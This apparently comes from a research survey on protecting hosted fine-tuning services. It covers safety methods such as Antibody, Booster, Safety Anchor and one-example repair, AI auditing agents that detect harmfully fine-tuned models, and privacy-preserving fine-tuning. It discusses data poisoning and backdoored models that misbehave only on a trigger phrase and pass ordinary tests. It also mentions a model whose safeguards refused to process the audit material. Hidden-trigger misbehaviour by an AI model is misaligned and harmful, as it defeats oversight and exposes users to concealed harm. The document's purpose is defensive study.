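Antibody keeps Booster's basic idea and adds protection during the customer's training. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Nguyen and colleagues say the first stage aims to produce a model that needs more training steps to become harmful.

One can picture the loss on harmful answers as the height of a landscape, with the model's weights as a position in it. Harmful fine-tuning moves the model downhill. The first stage looks for a flat place high up, where harmful examples produce only small gradients. It measures the remaining slope by

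$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

which is how far the harmful loss could fall if the weights moved by at most *ρ*. The bottom of a valley is also flat, but a model there would readily give harmful answers. Training on refusals at the same time keeps the model high up.

In practice, Antibody estimates the minimum with a single step, which makes this term almost identical to Booster's. The main difference is that Antibody recalculates *λ* at every step:

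$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \xi - \frac{g_{\text{sharp}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}$$

The two *g*'s are the gradients of the slope term and of the refusal loss, and *ξ* sets how quickly the slope must shrink. If training the model to refuse already shrinks the slope fast enough, *λ<sub>t</sub>* is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough to make up the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Booster this variable *λ*, its harmful-answer rate on a news task fell from 15.9% to 9.0%.

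Antibody also trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. The complete objective for the first stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

where *θ*<sub>pert</sub> is the set of weights after that step, and the last term is the loss on short, generic refusals.

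The second stage begins when the customer's file arrives. For each example, Antibody compares how likely the model is to give the customer's response *y<sub>i</sub>* and a generic refusal *y<sub>r</sub>*. It then turns the comparison into a weight within the current batch of *B* examples:

$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

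The setting *τ* controls how strongly the weights differ, and Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1. A safe model assigns a high probability to a refusal after a harmful request, so harmful examples tend to get low weights. The model then learns from the weighted sum of the gradients instead of their plain average.

Suppose a batch has one harmless and one harmful example, and each gradient has two numbers, one for progress on the customer's task and one for damage to refusals. Let the harmless gradient be (4, 0) and the harmful one (0, 4). Ordinary fine-tuning averages them to (2, 2). If the first stage has reduced the harmful gradient to (0, 1), the average is (2, 0.5). Now suppose the model assigns the harmless response 9.5 times the probability of a refusal, and the harmful response 0.5 times. Dividing each ratio by their sum, 10, gives weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so the update becomes (3.8,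 0.05). This update makes almost twice as much progress on the task as the plain average and does a tenth of the damage to refusals.

Unlike a filter, Antibody doesn't discard examples, and it recalculates the weights as the model learns. But the weights in each batch always add up to 1, so if every example in a batch is harmful, the model still learns from them at full strength. Only the first stage then offers protection. Like a filter, Antibody could also disadvantage a customer who trains a hate speech classifier.

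### Antibody's results

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on files for four tasks, with 20% harmful examples in each. The table shows the harmful-answer rate followed by the score on the customer's task.

| Customer's task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.3% / 92.7% | 14.3% / 92.6% | 1.5% / 93.6% |
| Topics of news articles | 34.6% / 85.4% | 15.9% / 86.7% | 1.2% / 87.3% |
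| School maths | 23.9% / 10.9% | 9.1% / 16.3% | 1.2% / 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% / 61.4% | 36.9% / 65.2% | 24.2% / 58.1% |

On the first three tasks, Antibody almost eliminated harmful answers and gave better task performance than ordinary fine-tuning. It did much worse on general instructions, where the model still answered about a quarter of the harmful requests and lost some performance. Harmful requests may be harder to tell apart from varied everyday instructions than from maths problems. Training on this task also ran for 100 passes over the data instead of 20, which could explain some of the damage.

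As the harmful share of the maths file rose from zero to 25%, Antibody's harmful-answer rate stayed between 0.9% and 1.3%, while the rate for ordinary fine-tuning rose from 2.1% to 27.9%. The method also did well on two models from 2024, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although Gemma answered 11.3% of harmful requests after training on film reviews. None of the models tested is recent, so the results are weak evidence about the models on sale now.

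The first stage alone was much less effective. On the maths file, flattening the landscape lowered the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training to 1.2%. Much of Antibody's success on this task therefore depends on reading the customer's examples.

Acting at both stages may matter more than Antibody's particular formulas. Nguyen and colleagues also prepared models with Booster and then trained them with Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and the provider's safety examples. Averaged over three tasks, this combination did slightly worse than Antibody on Llama (1.8% against 1.3%) but better on Gemma (2.7% against 4.7%).

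Safety training with Antibody took 5.8 hours instead of one, but the provider only has to do it once. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The protection weakened considerably when the training steps were ten times the usual size, but a provider that runs the training can limit the step size. Nguyen and colleagues have yet to extend the method to reinforcement fine-tuning, which has no example answers to weigh.

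### Safety Anchor and Surgery

Safety Anchor is based on the observation that a model can become harmful in many different ways. Lu and colleagues kept a model's weights close to their starting values during harmful training, and its rate of harmful answers still rose from 8% to 73%. They concluded that limits on the weights or on most activations leave too many other ways for the model to become harmful. But all of these ways must act through the model's final activations, which it uses to choose its next word.

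Their method therefore records the final activations of the safe starting model for a few harmful questions, called anchors, and penalises any change during the customer's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x'_k) \big\|^2$$

Here *x′<sub>k</sub>* is one of *K* anchor questions, and *h* is the final activation at its last token. With eight anchors, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-answer rate averaged 5.7% after training on partly harmful files, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Task performance was practically the same. A single anchor kept the rate below 10%, which means that holding the model steady on one question also protects it on many others.

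Surgery, a method from Liu and colleagues, acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Many heads concentrate on one token, often the first, whatever the text is about. Liu and colleagues measured whether each head did this more for harmful answers than for refusals, and penalised the heads that did. After fine-tuning on a maths file with 10% harmful examples, Llama 3 8B had a harmful-answer rate of 8.9% with Surgery and 27.6% without it. They argue that the penalised heads cause harmful behaviour, but this is less certain than the result, because their paper contradicts itself on whether switching those heads off makes the model more or less harmful.

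*Jailbreak to Protect*, by Ham, Jang and colleagues, shares Antibody's goal of keeping harmful gradients small. During the customer's training, the provider attaches a temporary add-on that already makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the model has little left to learn from harmful examples. The provider then removes this add-on and merges in a second one trained to refuse. Both add-ons are trained once and reused for every customer.

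### Repair with one example

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful examples, then tried to repair them by training on a single request about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the harmful training and fell to zero after the repair. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B also recovered, but only to slightly below their starting rates of 23.6% and 12.1%. The repair therefore left these two models fairly unsafe, as they had been before the harmful training.

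This seems to be because different refusals teach the model nearly the same thing. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped heavily with the average gradient from a set of them (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap). The choice of example still matters. For Llama 2, two general refusals reduced the rate to zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose the example using the harmful data and the customer's task data. But the same refusal worked on all three models, so a provider could probably reuse it without looking at a new customer's file.

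A provider could routinely repair every customised model without first finding out which ones are unsafe. This would help with models that misbehave only when given a secret phrase and so pass ordinary tests. The repair cut Llama 3.1's harmful-answer rate with such a phrase from 92.7% to zero. It also worked on models trained on harmless data. On OpenAI's service, GPT-4.1 answered 12.4% of harmful requests after training on database queries and none after the repair, which used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI allows.

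All these tests counted answers to harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repair would also work for emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with correct answers instead of refusals.

### What knowing the customer's format is worth

An older approach is to mix safety examples into the customer's file. Qi and colleagues found that this made GPT-3.5 Turbo considerably safer but did not restore its original safety. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) got better results than existing alternatives by making the safety examples imitate the format and prompting style of the customer's task.

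The same task can be safe or unsafe to train on, depending on how the prompts are written. GPT-3.5 answered no harmful requests before fine-tuning. Training it on a public set of everyday reasoning questions in a normal format did not raise its harmful-answer rate, but training it on the same questions in several other prompt styles raised the rate significantly. Generic refusals may do little to protect a model when a user's request resembles the customer's training prompts.

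A provider might be able to use this method without seeing the data. A hospital could give the provider its prompt with the patient's details left out, and the provider could write refusals in the same layout. The hospital would reveal how it uses the model but none of its records. The provider would have to trust that the blank prompt matched the real file, so this would work better for honest customers than malicious ones.

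### Familiar harmful data

Most of these methods rely on harmful examples the provider has collected, so a fair test should use a customer file whose harmful data comes from a different source, but few of the tests do. In their main experiments, Antibody, Booster, Safety Anchor and Surgery all use BeaverTails for both the provider's examples and the harmful data in the customer's file. BeaverTails is a public collection of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm.

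Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Booster's tests used different examples "in the same distribution" for the provider's harmful data and the customer's. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the sets in earlier studies overlapped, and created three separate ones for safety training, customer training and testing. Lu and colleagues also used separate sets. But sets drawn from the same collection still resemble each other, so the tests probably make unknown data look easier to handle than it is.

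Liu and colleagues also tested Surgery with questions from two other collections. The harmful-answer rate was 9.5% on one and 13.0% on the other, compared with 28.8% and 30.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The protection therefore extends to unfamiliar questions, but the harmful examples in the customer's file still came from the familiar source. The one-example repair has better evidence on this point, because Zhang and colleagues took their candidate safety examples from a different collection and checked that none appeared among the test requests.

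Nguyen and colleagues tried Antibody on a file containing 100 harmful examples from Qi's study. It still gave most of them lower scores than the harmless examples. This is encouraging, but the researchers reported only the scores, not how often the customised model then answered harmful requests.

In another experiment, reducing the provider's collection from 4,972 examples to 1,000 tripled Booster's average harmful-answer rate from 13.1% to 39.3% and raised Antibody's from 1.3% to 6.4%. Narrower coverage may not be the only cause, because a smaller collection also means less safety training overall. Still, the result suggests that a customer's file from an entirely different source could be even harder to defend against.

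### TamperBench

Developers of these methods nearly always report that their own method works best, and results for the same method vary widely between papers. Booster's average harmful-answer rate was 19.0% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 62.3% in tests by Lu and colleagues, who used a newer model and half the share of harmful data.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SafeTuneBed, tested seven methods that act before customer training, including Booster and the memory-saving version of Vaccine. The researchers applied each method to three models with 8 billion weights. For each kind of harmful modification, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it complied and how specific and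 convincing it was.

None of the seven methods protected the models effectively. The unprotected instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.85. Booster and three other methods changed the average by no more than 0.04 on that model and on Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered it to 0.79 on the Llama model but had no effect on the other two models. The Vaccine variant and one other method reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, while their harmfulness scores remained at 0.70 or more.

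These tests are harsher than anything a customer could do through a hosted service. The attacker in them has the weights and can choose any training settings, whereas a provider can limit the number of passes through the data and the size of the training steps. Hossain and colleagues also ran a milder test, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps, after tuning the protection for it. Booster then reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but only reduced that of the basic Llama 3 8B to 0.41. Even the better result applies to a small job, since 64 steps is about one pass through a file of 1,000 examples with the batches of 16 that Nguyen and colleagues used.

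TamperBench did not test Safety Anchor, Surgery, one-example repair or Antibody's second stage. These methods require the provider to control the training, and the evidence for them still comes mainly from their developers.

For a hosted service, methods like Booster seem most useful as a backup to a file check. The check can reject files with a lot of harmful data, and the prepared model may withstand the small share that gets through. If a customer doesn't allow the check, the file could contain so much harmful data that the preparation would probably fail. The provider could still limit the training, repair the customised model afterwards and test it before the customer uses it.

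## Auditing a customised model with an AI agent

OpenAI and Microsoft test customised models before deployment, but a standard test can miss a model that behaves badly only in particular circumstances. An expert who studied the customer's training file could think of more revealing questions, but providers run far too many fine-tuning jobs for experts to review each one. Researchers have therefore tried giving the work to an AI agent, a language model that plans its own investigation and carries it out with software tools.

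The idea of using AI agents as auditors comes from research on hidden goals in AI models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers used agents because skilled human auditors were hard to recruit and could not repeat an investigation once they knew the answer. Many copies of an agent can start from the same point and work in parallel.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) adapted the method to fine-tuning services in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor has to decide whether a model has anything wrong with it, whereas Anthropic's agents investigated models already known to have a problem. The auditor's mistakes would also affect paying customers.

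### Why the auditor needs the file and both models

The auditor can read the customer's training file and question both the customised model and the starting model. In one published audit, the file had 1,000 examples, 1% of which served to weaken the model's refusals. The auditor noticed an unusual instruction in those examples and tested its effect using a standard set of harmful requests. The customised model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 51.0% of the time with the instruction from the file. The starting model did so only 5.3% of the time with the instruction from the file, so the fine-tuning had caused most of the change.

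The auditor had a reason to try that instruction only because it had access to the file, and it needed the starting model to rule out that the instruction alone would make any model comply.

Other experiments confirm how much the training file helps. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that could send up to 20 messages to both models but could not see the training data. The agent usually failed to discover a topic that the customised model revealed only after a certain phrase, but it did well when the researchers told it the phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents an audit that does not need the file, but the auditor needs a list of possible tasks that includes the affected one.

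Comparing a model's answers from before and after fine-tuning can be enough to detect a broad change. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that made this comparison correctly reported that one customised model gave harmful and unethical advice. It missed a subtler change in another, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman.

Egler and colleagues gave their auditor six tools. It can view training examples one at a time, or have a cheaper model search the file for suspicious lines in batches of 100. It can put the same question to both models. It can run the benchmark of 330 harmful requests from Qi's experiments, either in its standard form or adapted to something it found in the file. It can also write and run short programs.

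The auditor chooses which tools to use and when to stop, typically after about 20 steps. It then writes a report and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means minimal risk, 5 or 6 means moderate risk, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures. The provider sets a threshold and flags every job whose score reaches it.

### Detection with different tools

The auditor in the main experiment was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, which had no special training for the task. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make eight harmful and five legitimate customised models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

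Several of the harmful models normally refused harmful requests but complied when the user included a particular instruction or phrase. Two took harmful requests and gave answers in disguised form. The set also included Betley's insecure-code model and, as in Cloud's work, a model trained on number sequences generated by a misaligned model. The legitimate models were trained on Alpaca, a similar dataset called HelpSteer, protein sequences paired with diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and the educational version of Betley's insecure-code data.

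For each combination of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of legitimate ones. The table shows how the detection rate varies with the false positive rate the provider tolerates.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
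| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten pooled audits with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful models at a 1% false positive rate, almost three times as many as with the standard benchmark alone. Questioning both models was nearly useless without the training data, because the auditor had to guess what to ask.

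Giving the auditor more tools did not always help. When Egler and colleagues provided summaries as well as the data, questions and adapted benchmark, the detection rate without false positives fell from 45.3% to zero. A rate of zero means that at least one audit gave a legitimate model a score as high as any harmful model received. A tool that searches a whole file for suspicious lines will find some in harmless files too. In HelpSteer, for example, the tool flagged requests about document shredding and anarchist organisations, though the auditor in that case recognised them as harmless.

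The last column of the table suggests that these differences are smaller than they look. At a 5% false positive rate, all single-audit combinations that included the adapted benchmark caught 57% to 60% of the harmful models. The gaps are large only at the strictest settings, where one or two audits of legitimate models determine the result.

Pooling audits reduced the noise. Ten auditors examined the same job separately, then an eleventh read their conclusions, checked their full records where necessary, ran further tests and gave the final score. When auditors could only read the training data and question both models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of harmful models without a false positive, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools.

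The 56.2% is an average over very different cases. With all tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught each of the eight harmful models at least sometimes, but it rarely caught the one trained on number sequences, whose training file contains nothing a reader would notice. In one published audit, it gave that model a 6. In an audit of the insecure-code model, it found many security flaws and a harmful-answer rate of 11%, but concluded that the problem was concentrated in code. It gave the model an 8, below the threshold, and so missed the broad misalignment that makes this case worrying.

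### Legitimate models with high scores

There were good reasons for some of the legitimate models' high scores. The protein model confidently named a disease for sequences absent from its training data, where the starting model had expressed uncertainty. It also answered some harmful requests about proteins that the starting model refused. The Kashmiri model still refused harmful requests in English, German and French but tried to answer them in Kashmiri. Those answers were mostly gibberish, and the auditor gave the model a 4. The model trained on the teaching version of insecure code scored 6 because it wrote flawed code for ordinary requests without any warning.

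Egler and colleagues classed a model as harmful or legitimate by the purpose of its training, but the auditor scored the danger it found in the model. This mismatch matters less if the provider responds to a flag by starting a repair, since a biologist whose model now answers dangerous questions would probably want to know. But if the provider treats a flag as evidence of abuse and suspends the account, flagging the biologist's model is a serious mistake.

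An auditor can also get a harmful answer from almost any model if it tries enough approaches. In one audit of the Alpaca model, the auditor found a form of harmful request that the starting model refused and the customised model answered. Egler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in how they defined the problem. A fair comparison would require the auditor to try equally hard with the starting model, since otherwise harmful answers produced by the auditor's efforts could be wrongly attributed to the customer's data.

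### Base rates

A provider would mostly see legitimate jobs, whereas most of the models in the experiment were harmful. If *π* is the share of jobs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged job really is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If a provider runs 100,000 jobs and 100 are harmful, an auditor with a detection rate of 56.2% flags about 56 of the harmful jobs and misses 44. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate jobs. About one in 19 of the 1,055 flagged jobs is therefore harmful.

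Nobody knows the true share of harmful jobs, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs were harmful, more than a third of the flags would be correct. The false positive rate matters just as much. For half the flags to be correct when one job in 1,000 is harmful, the auditor could wrongly flag only about one legitimate job in 1,800. Raising the detection rate from 56% to 100% would only increase the share of correct flags from one in 19 to one in 11.

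The pooled audits look better in this calculation, with 49 correct flags and no wrong ones, but that assumes a false-positive rate of zero. Even 100 audits of legitimate models without a false positive would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 wrong flags.

### How reliable the rates are

The 1% false positive rate with all tools comes from one audit out of 100, which gave a legitimate model a 9. The provider could avoid that false alarm only by raising the threshold to 10, which would reduce the detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%. Egler and colleagues chose the threshold and calculated the detection rate from the same audits, so the threshold might work less well on new jobs.

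The 100 audits are also less informative than audits of 100 different jobs would be, because they cover only five legitimate models. Auditing the Alpaca model 20 times shows how much the auditor's score varies, but not how it would score a model trained on an insurer's claims or a novelist's drafts. Even if none of the five models caused a false alarm, as many as 45% of legitimate customers could have a file that would. At that rate, a random sample of five customers would include none of them about one time in 20.

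In malware detection, unfamiliar data can cause many more false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a filter that selects suspicious programs for closer examination. It selected 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools, but 29.9% of those built with unfamiliar ones. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, unfamiliar tools raise the share of programs that need examining from about 0.2% to 30%. Nobody has shown that an auditing agent would perform as badly on unfamiliar data, but many customers' files would be unlike the five in the experiment.

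The detection rate may underestimate the share of all harmful jobs an auditor would catch, because Egler and colleagues deliberately chose harmful models that had passed OpenAI's existing checks. OpenAI's public moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the harmful training files, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, one of the legitimate collections. An auditor would presumably catch a larger share if the test also included files full of openly harmful answers. But a provider's file check should already stop those files, so the provider would need an auditor for the harder cases.

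The rate may overstate how well the agent does on new kinds of attack. All eight attacks came from published research, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude had read about at least one kind during its own training, namely models with hidden triggers. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, also raises doubts, because the difficulty of an audit varied considerably with how the developers had trained the behaviour into the model, and tools that worked on one group of models often failed on another. Egler and colleagues tried to mislead their own auditor and failed, but expect that a more skilled adversary might succeed.

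A provider could measure the rates much better than outside researchers can. To establish with reasonable confidence that the auditor wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,800 legitimate jobs, it would have to test the auditor on about 5,300 different legitimate jobs without a single false alarm. Outside researchers would spend more than $600,000 fine-tuning that many models at $120 each, the average price Egler and colleagues paid. A large provider already has the models, and needs only the customers' permission and some way to confirm that the jobs were legitimate.

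### Cost and human review

An audit in which the agent read the training data and questioned both models took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average price of the fine-tuning. With this cheaper set of tools, the agent caught 20.3% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate. The benchmark and summaries add to the cost. Pooling would cost more than $10 per job, or upwards of 8% of the average price, because it means running the cheaper audit ten times and then paying for another auditor.

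Audits are expensive relative to small jobs. Even the cheapest audit would have cost over five times as much as Qi's ten-example job, but that job did too much damage for a provider to exempt small jobs from auditing. The provider could charge a minimum fee, or audit every job once and pool the results of ten audits only for jobs with worrying scores. The second option would reduce false alarms but would not catch a harmful model that passed the first audit.

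People would then have to review the flags. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a paper on attacks on energy forecasts, measures this burden as false alerts per day, because detection rates alone don't show how much work the alerts create. If the provider in the example runs its 100,000 jobs in a year, it would get about three flags a day. Reviewing a year's flags at an hour each would take one person a little over half a working year, which a large company could afford. However, 999 customers would have to wait for a decision on a model that had nothing wrong with it.

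With only one flag in 19 correct, automatic blocking would turn away 18 legitimate customers for every abuser. A flag is better treated as a reason for a person to look. The auditor's report contains the suspicious examples, the questions the auditor asked and both models' answers, so a reviewer can check in minutes whether the starting model refused and the customised one complied. This assumes the reviewer is allowed to read the customer's data, which privacy terms can rule out.

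The reviewer could then release the model, ask the customer about its purpose, require a repair, or refuse to deploy it. Repeating the audit would help only with random errors. If the protein model scores high because it gives overconfident medical answers, the next auditor will probably notice the same thing.

Reviewers should also see a customer's earlier jobs. If each audit independently has a 56% chance of catching a harmful job, an abuser who submits three has an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor, but also a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that judges each job separately would probably let the abuser through, but could still stop them by holding the customer's other models after a flag.

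### Later work on comparing models

Researchers have since developed individual parts of the method, but nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment. Most people will soon be unable to repeat it exactly because OpenAI is closing the service that Egler and colleagues used.

A stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 might make a better auditor. Egler and colleagues attribute the detection of disguised requests to the model's ability to work out the disguise from a few examples, which earlier models lacked. But greater skill may also bring more false alarms. Of the three auditors they compared, Claude was the best at exposing harmful models but also gave more high scores to legitimate ones. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely gave a false alarm, but it missed the harmful models. A provider might also need an auditor without the usual safeguards. Egler and colleagues could not use Claude Opus 4, a more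 capable model, because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made customised models describe what they had learned. The team fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, and trained one adapter that made every copy report its own habit. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new customised version of the same model and ask that version about unusual behaviour.

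They tried this on nine models whose training had taught them to comply with disguised harmful requests. A program condensed each model's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. That is close to Egler's 56.2%, but all nine models were harmful, so the test couldn't measure false positives. Shenoy and colleagues say the false positive rate is high, because models without an implanted habit tend to report habits from the adapter's training. The method takes a lot of resources to set up but few to apply, and it doesn't need the customer's file. At present it seems more useful for suggesting questions to an auditor than for deciding which customers to flag.

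An auditor can also examine how the model has changed internally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave an agent access to the models from before and after fine-tuning, and a readout of the differences between their activations, so that it could work out what the fine-tuning had taught. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities the two models assign to possible next tokens, which can reveal a hidden aim even when the text is unrelated to it. Egler and colleagues hope that internal tools like these will raise the detection rate. The provider has access to the weights, so it could add these tools without asking the customer for anything more.

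Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, went further and compared only the weights. Their method, TRACE, needs neither the training file nor any answers from the customised model. The provider first trains reference models on purely harmful answers, on refusals and on harmless tasks. It then describes the customised model's change in weights as a mixture of the average harmful change and the average non-harmful one:

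$$\theta - \theta_0 \approx a\,\mu_{\text{harmful}} + b\,\mu_{\text{other}}, \qquad s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> and *θ* are the weights before and after fine-tuning, each *μ* is an average change from the reference models, and *a* and *b* are the non-negative amounts that fit best. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9, the score *s* is 0.25. A higher score means the change looks more like harmful training, but it is not an estimate of the share of harmful examples.

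On four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the score rose almost perfectly in step with the share of harmful examples. Replacing the harmful answers with refusals of the same requests kept the score much lower. This would help customers who train on refusals or on replies to hate speech. TRACE separated harmful from harmless models with an AUC of 0.911 on data that resembled the reference data and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar data. It's odd that the familiar data was harder, but the two tests may not have been equally demanding.

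Bao and colleagues also tested CANARY, a rival method that compares a model's activations on a few prompts before and after fine-tuning. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) reported an AUC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the training data was harmful, but Bao and colleagues measured between 0.66 and 0.74. Parekh's main tests used a model with half a billion weights and harmful medical advice, whereas Bao and colleagues used much larger models and different data, and had to adapt the method themselves. The gap is large enough to justify caution about any detector that only its developers have tested, including TRACE.

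TRACE may also miss models that become misaligned without learning to comply with harmful requests, because its harmful references come only from compliance training. An AUC near 1 doesn't show that its false positive rate is as low as the base-rate calculation requires. TRACE's harmless references cover only conversation, maths and code, so a provider would want to test it on data like the protein or Kashmiri files before using it to flag customers. If it passed, the provider could use it to check a model whose training file nobody is allowed to read.

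## Fine-tuning without showing the provider the data

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to draft discharge letters, using thousands of old letters as training data. It isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and the provider of the model it wants won't share the weights. The hospital could instead train an open-weight model on its own computers. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that organisations with sensitive data often do this and accept a weaker model. Researchers have designed several methods that aim to let a customer fine-tune a provider's model while keeping the training data secret.

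Most of these designs assume an "honest-but-curious" provider, which carries out the agreed steps correctly but tries to work out the customer's text from everything it receives. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) judges designs by five competing aims, none of which is safety: the usefulness of the customised model, the privacy of the training data, the privacy of later prompts, the secrecy of the provider's model, and the amount of data the two sides must exchange.

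### Split learning

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In split learning, the hospital runs the first and last few layers and the provider runs the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a training step roughly as follows:

1. The hospital runs a letter through the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the provider.
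2. The provider runs them through the middle layers and sends the result back.
3. The hospital runs the last layers and computes the loss by comparing the predictions with the real letter.
4. The gradients travel back along the same route, and each side can update its own layers.

A simpler version leaves the last layers with the provider and halves the traffic, but the hospital then has to send the correct answers too. For a language model, the correct answer at each position is the next token, so the provider would receive the text of the letter.

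Even in the four-step version, the provider can often reconstruct the text from the activations. Shi and colleagues tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, which they fine-tuned on science questions. They scored each reconstruction by its overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect copy.

| Design | Accuracy | Reconstruction in training | Reconstruction in use | Data exchanged in training |
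|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.4% | – | – | – |
| Split learning | 31.4% | 89.4 | 84.6 | 15.2 GB |
| Split learning with protection | 30.7% | 37.7 | 30.1 | 4.6 GB |
| Offsite tuning | 29.1% | – | 100 | 3.5 GB |
| Offsite tuning with protection in use | 29.0% | – | 30.4 | 2.6 GB |

The protection rounds the activations and trains the first layers so that the activations resemble the text less. It reduces accuracy only slightly, but a patient's name or diagnosis could still leak at a score of 38. Traffic depends heavily on the dataset. Unprotected split learning exchanged 326 GB on a set of questions about everyday physics.

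Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain why adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. If the provider has a copy of the last layers, it can apply them to the activations and read off the next token. Enough noise to prevent this also ruins the training, because the hospital's copy of those layers has to make the same prediction. Their prototype, PrivPair, gives the hospital two small secret add-ons, one that scrambles the activations before they leave and another that makes the provider's reply usable again. Jin and colleagues report strong privacy with a modest loss of usefulness.

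### Offsite tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) moves the whole training run to the customer. The provider leaves out some of the middle layers of its model to make a weaker stand-in for that section, called an emulator, and sends it to the customer along with the real first and last layers. The customer trains these outer layers with the emulator between them and returns only the outer layers, which the provider attaches to the full middle section.

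With OPT-1.3B, offsite tuning gave 29.0% accuracy on the science questions, compared with 31.4% for full fine-tuning. The hospital would get only 24.8% if it used the emulator instead, so it still needs the provider. The loss was larger for another model on a set of open questions, where offsite tuning reached 19.9% and full fine-tuning reached 26.4%.

The provider sees no training text but reveals part of its model, and Shi and colleagues do not establish how much an emulator reveals. The hospital's later prompts still reach the provider as plain text, which is why the score in the table is 100. Shi and colleagues reduced the score to 30.4 by letting the hospital keep the outer layers and send protected activations.

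### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn from a result by adding random noise to it. One version for text requires that

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\eta\, d(x, x')} \, \Pr[M(x') = y]$$

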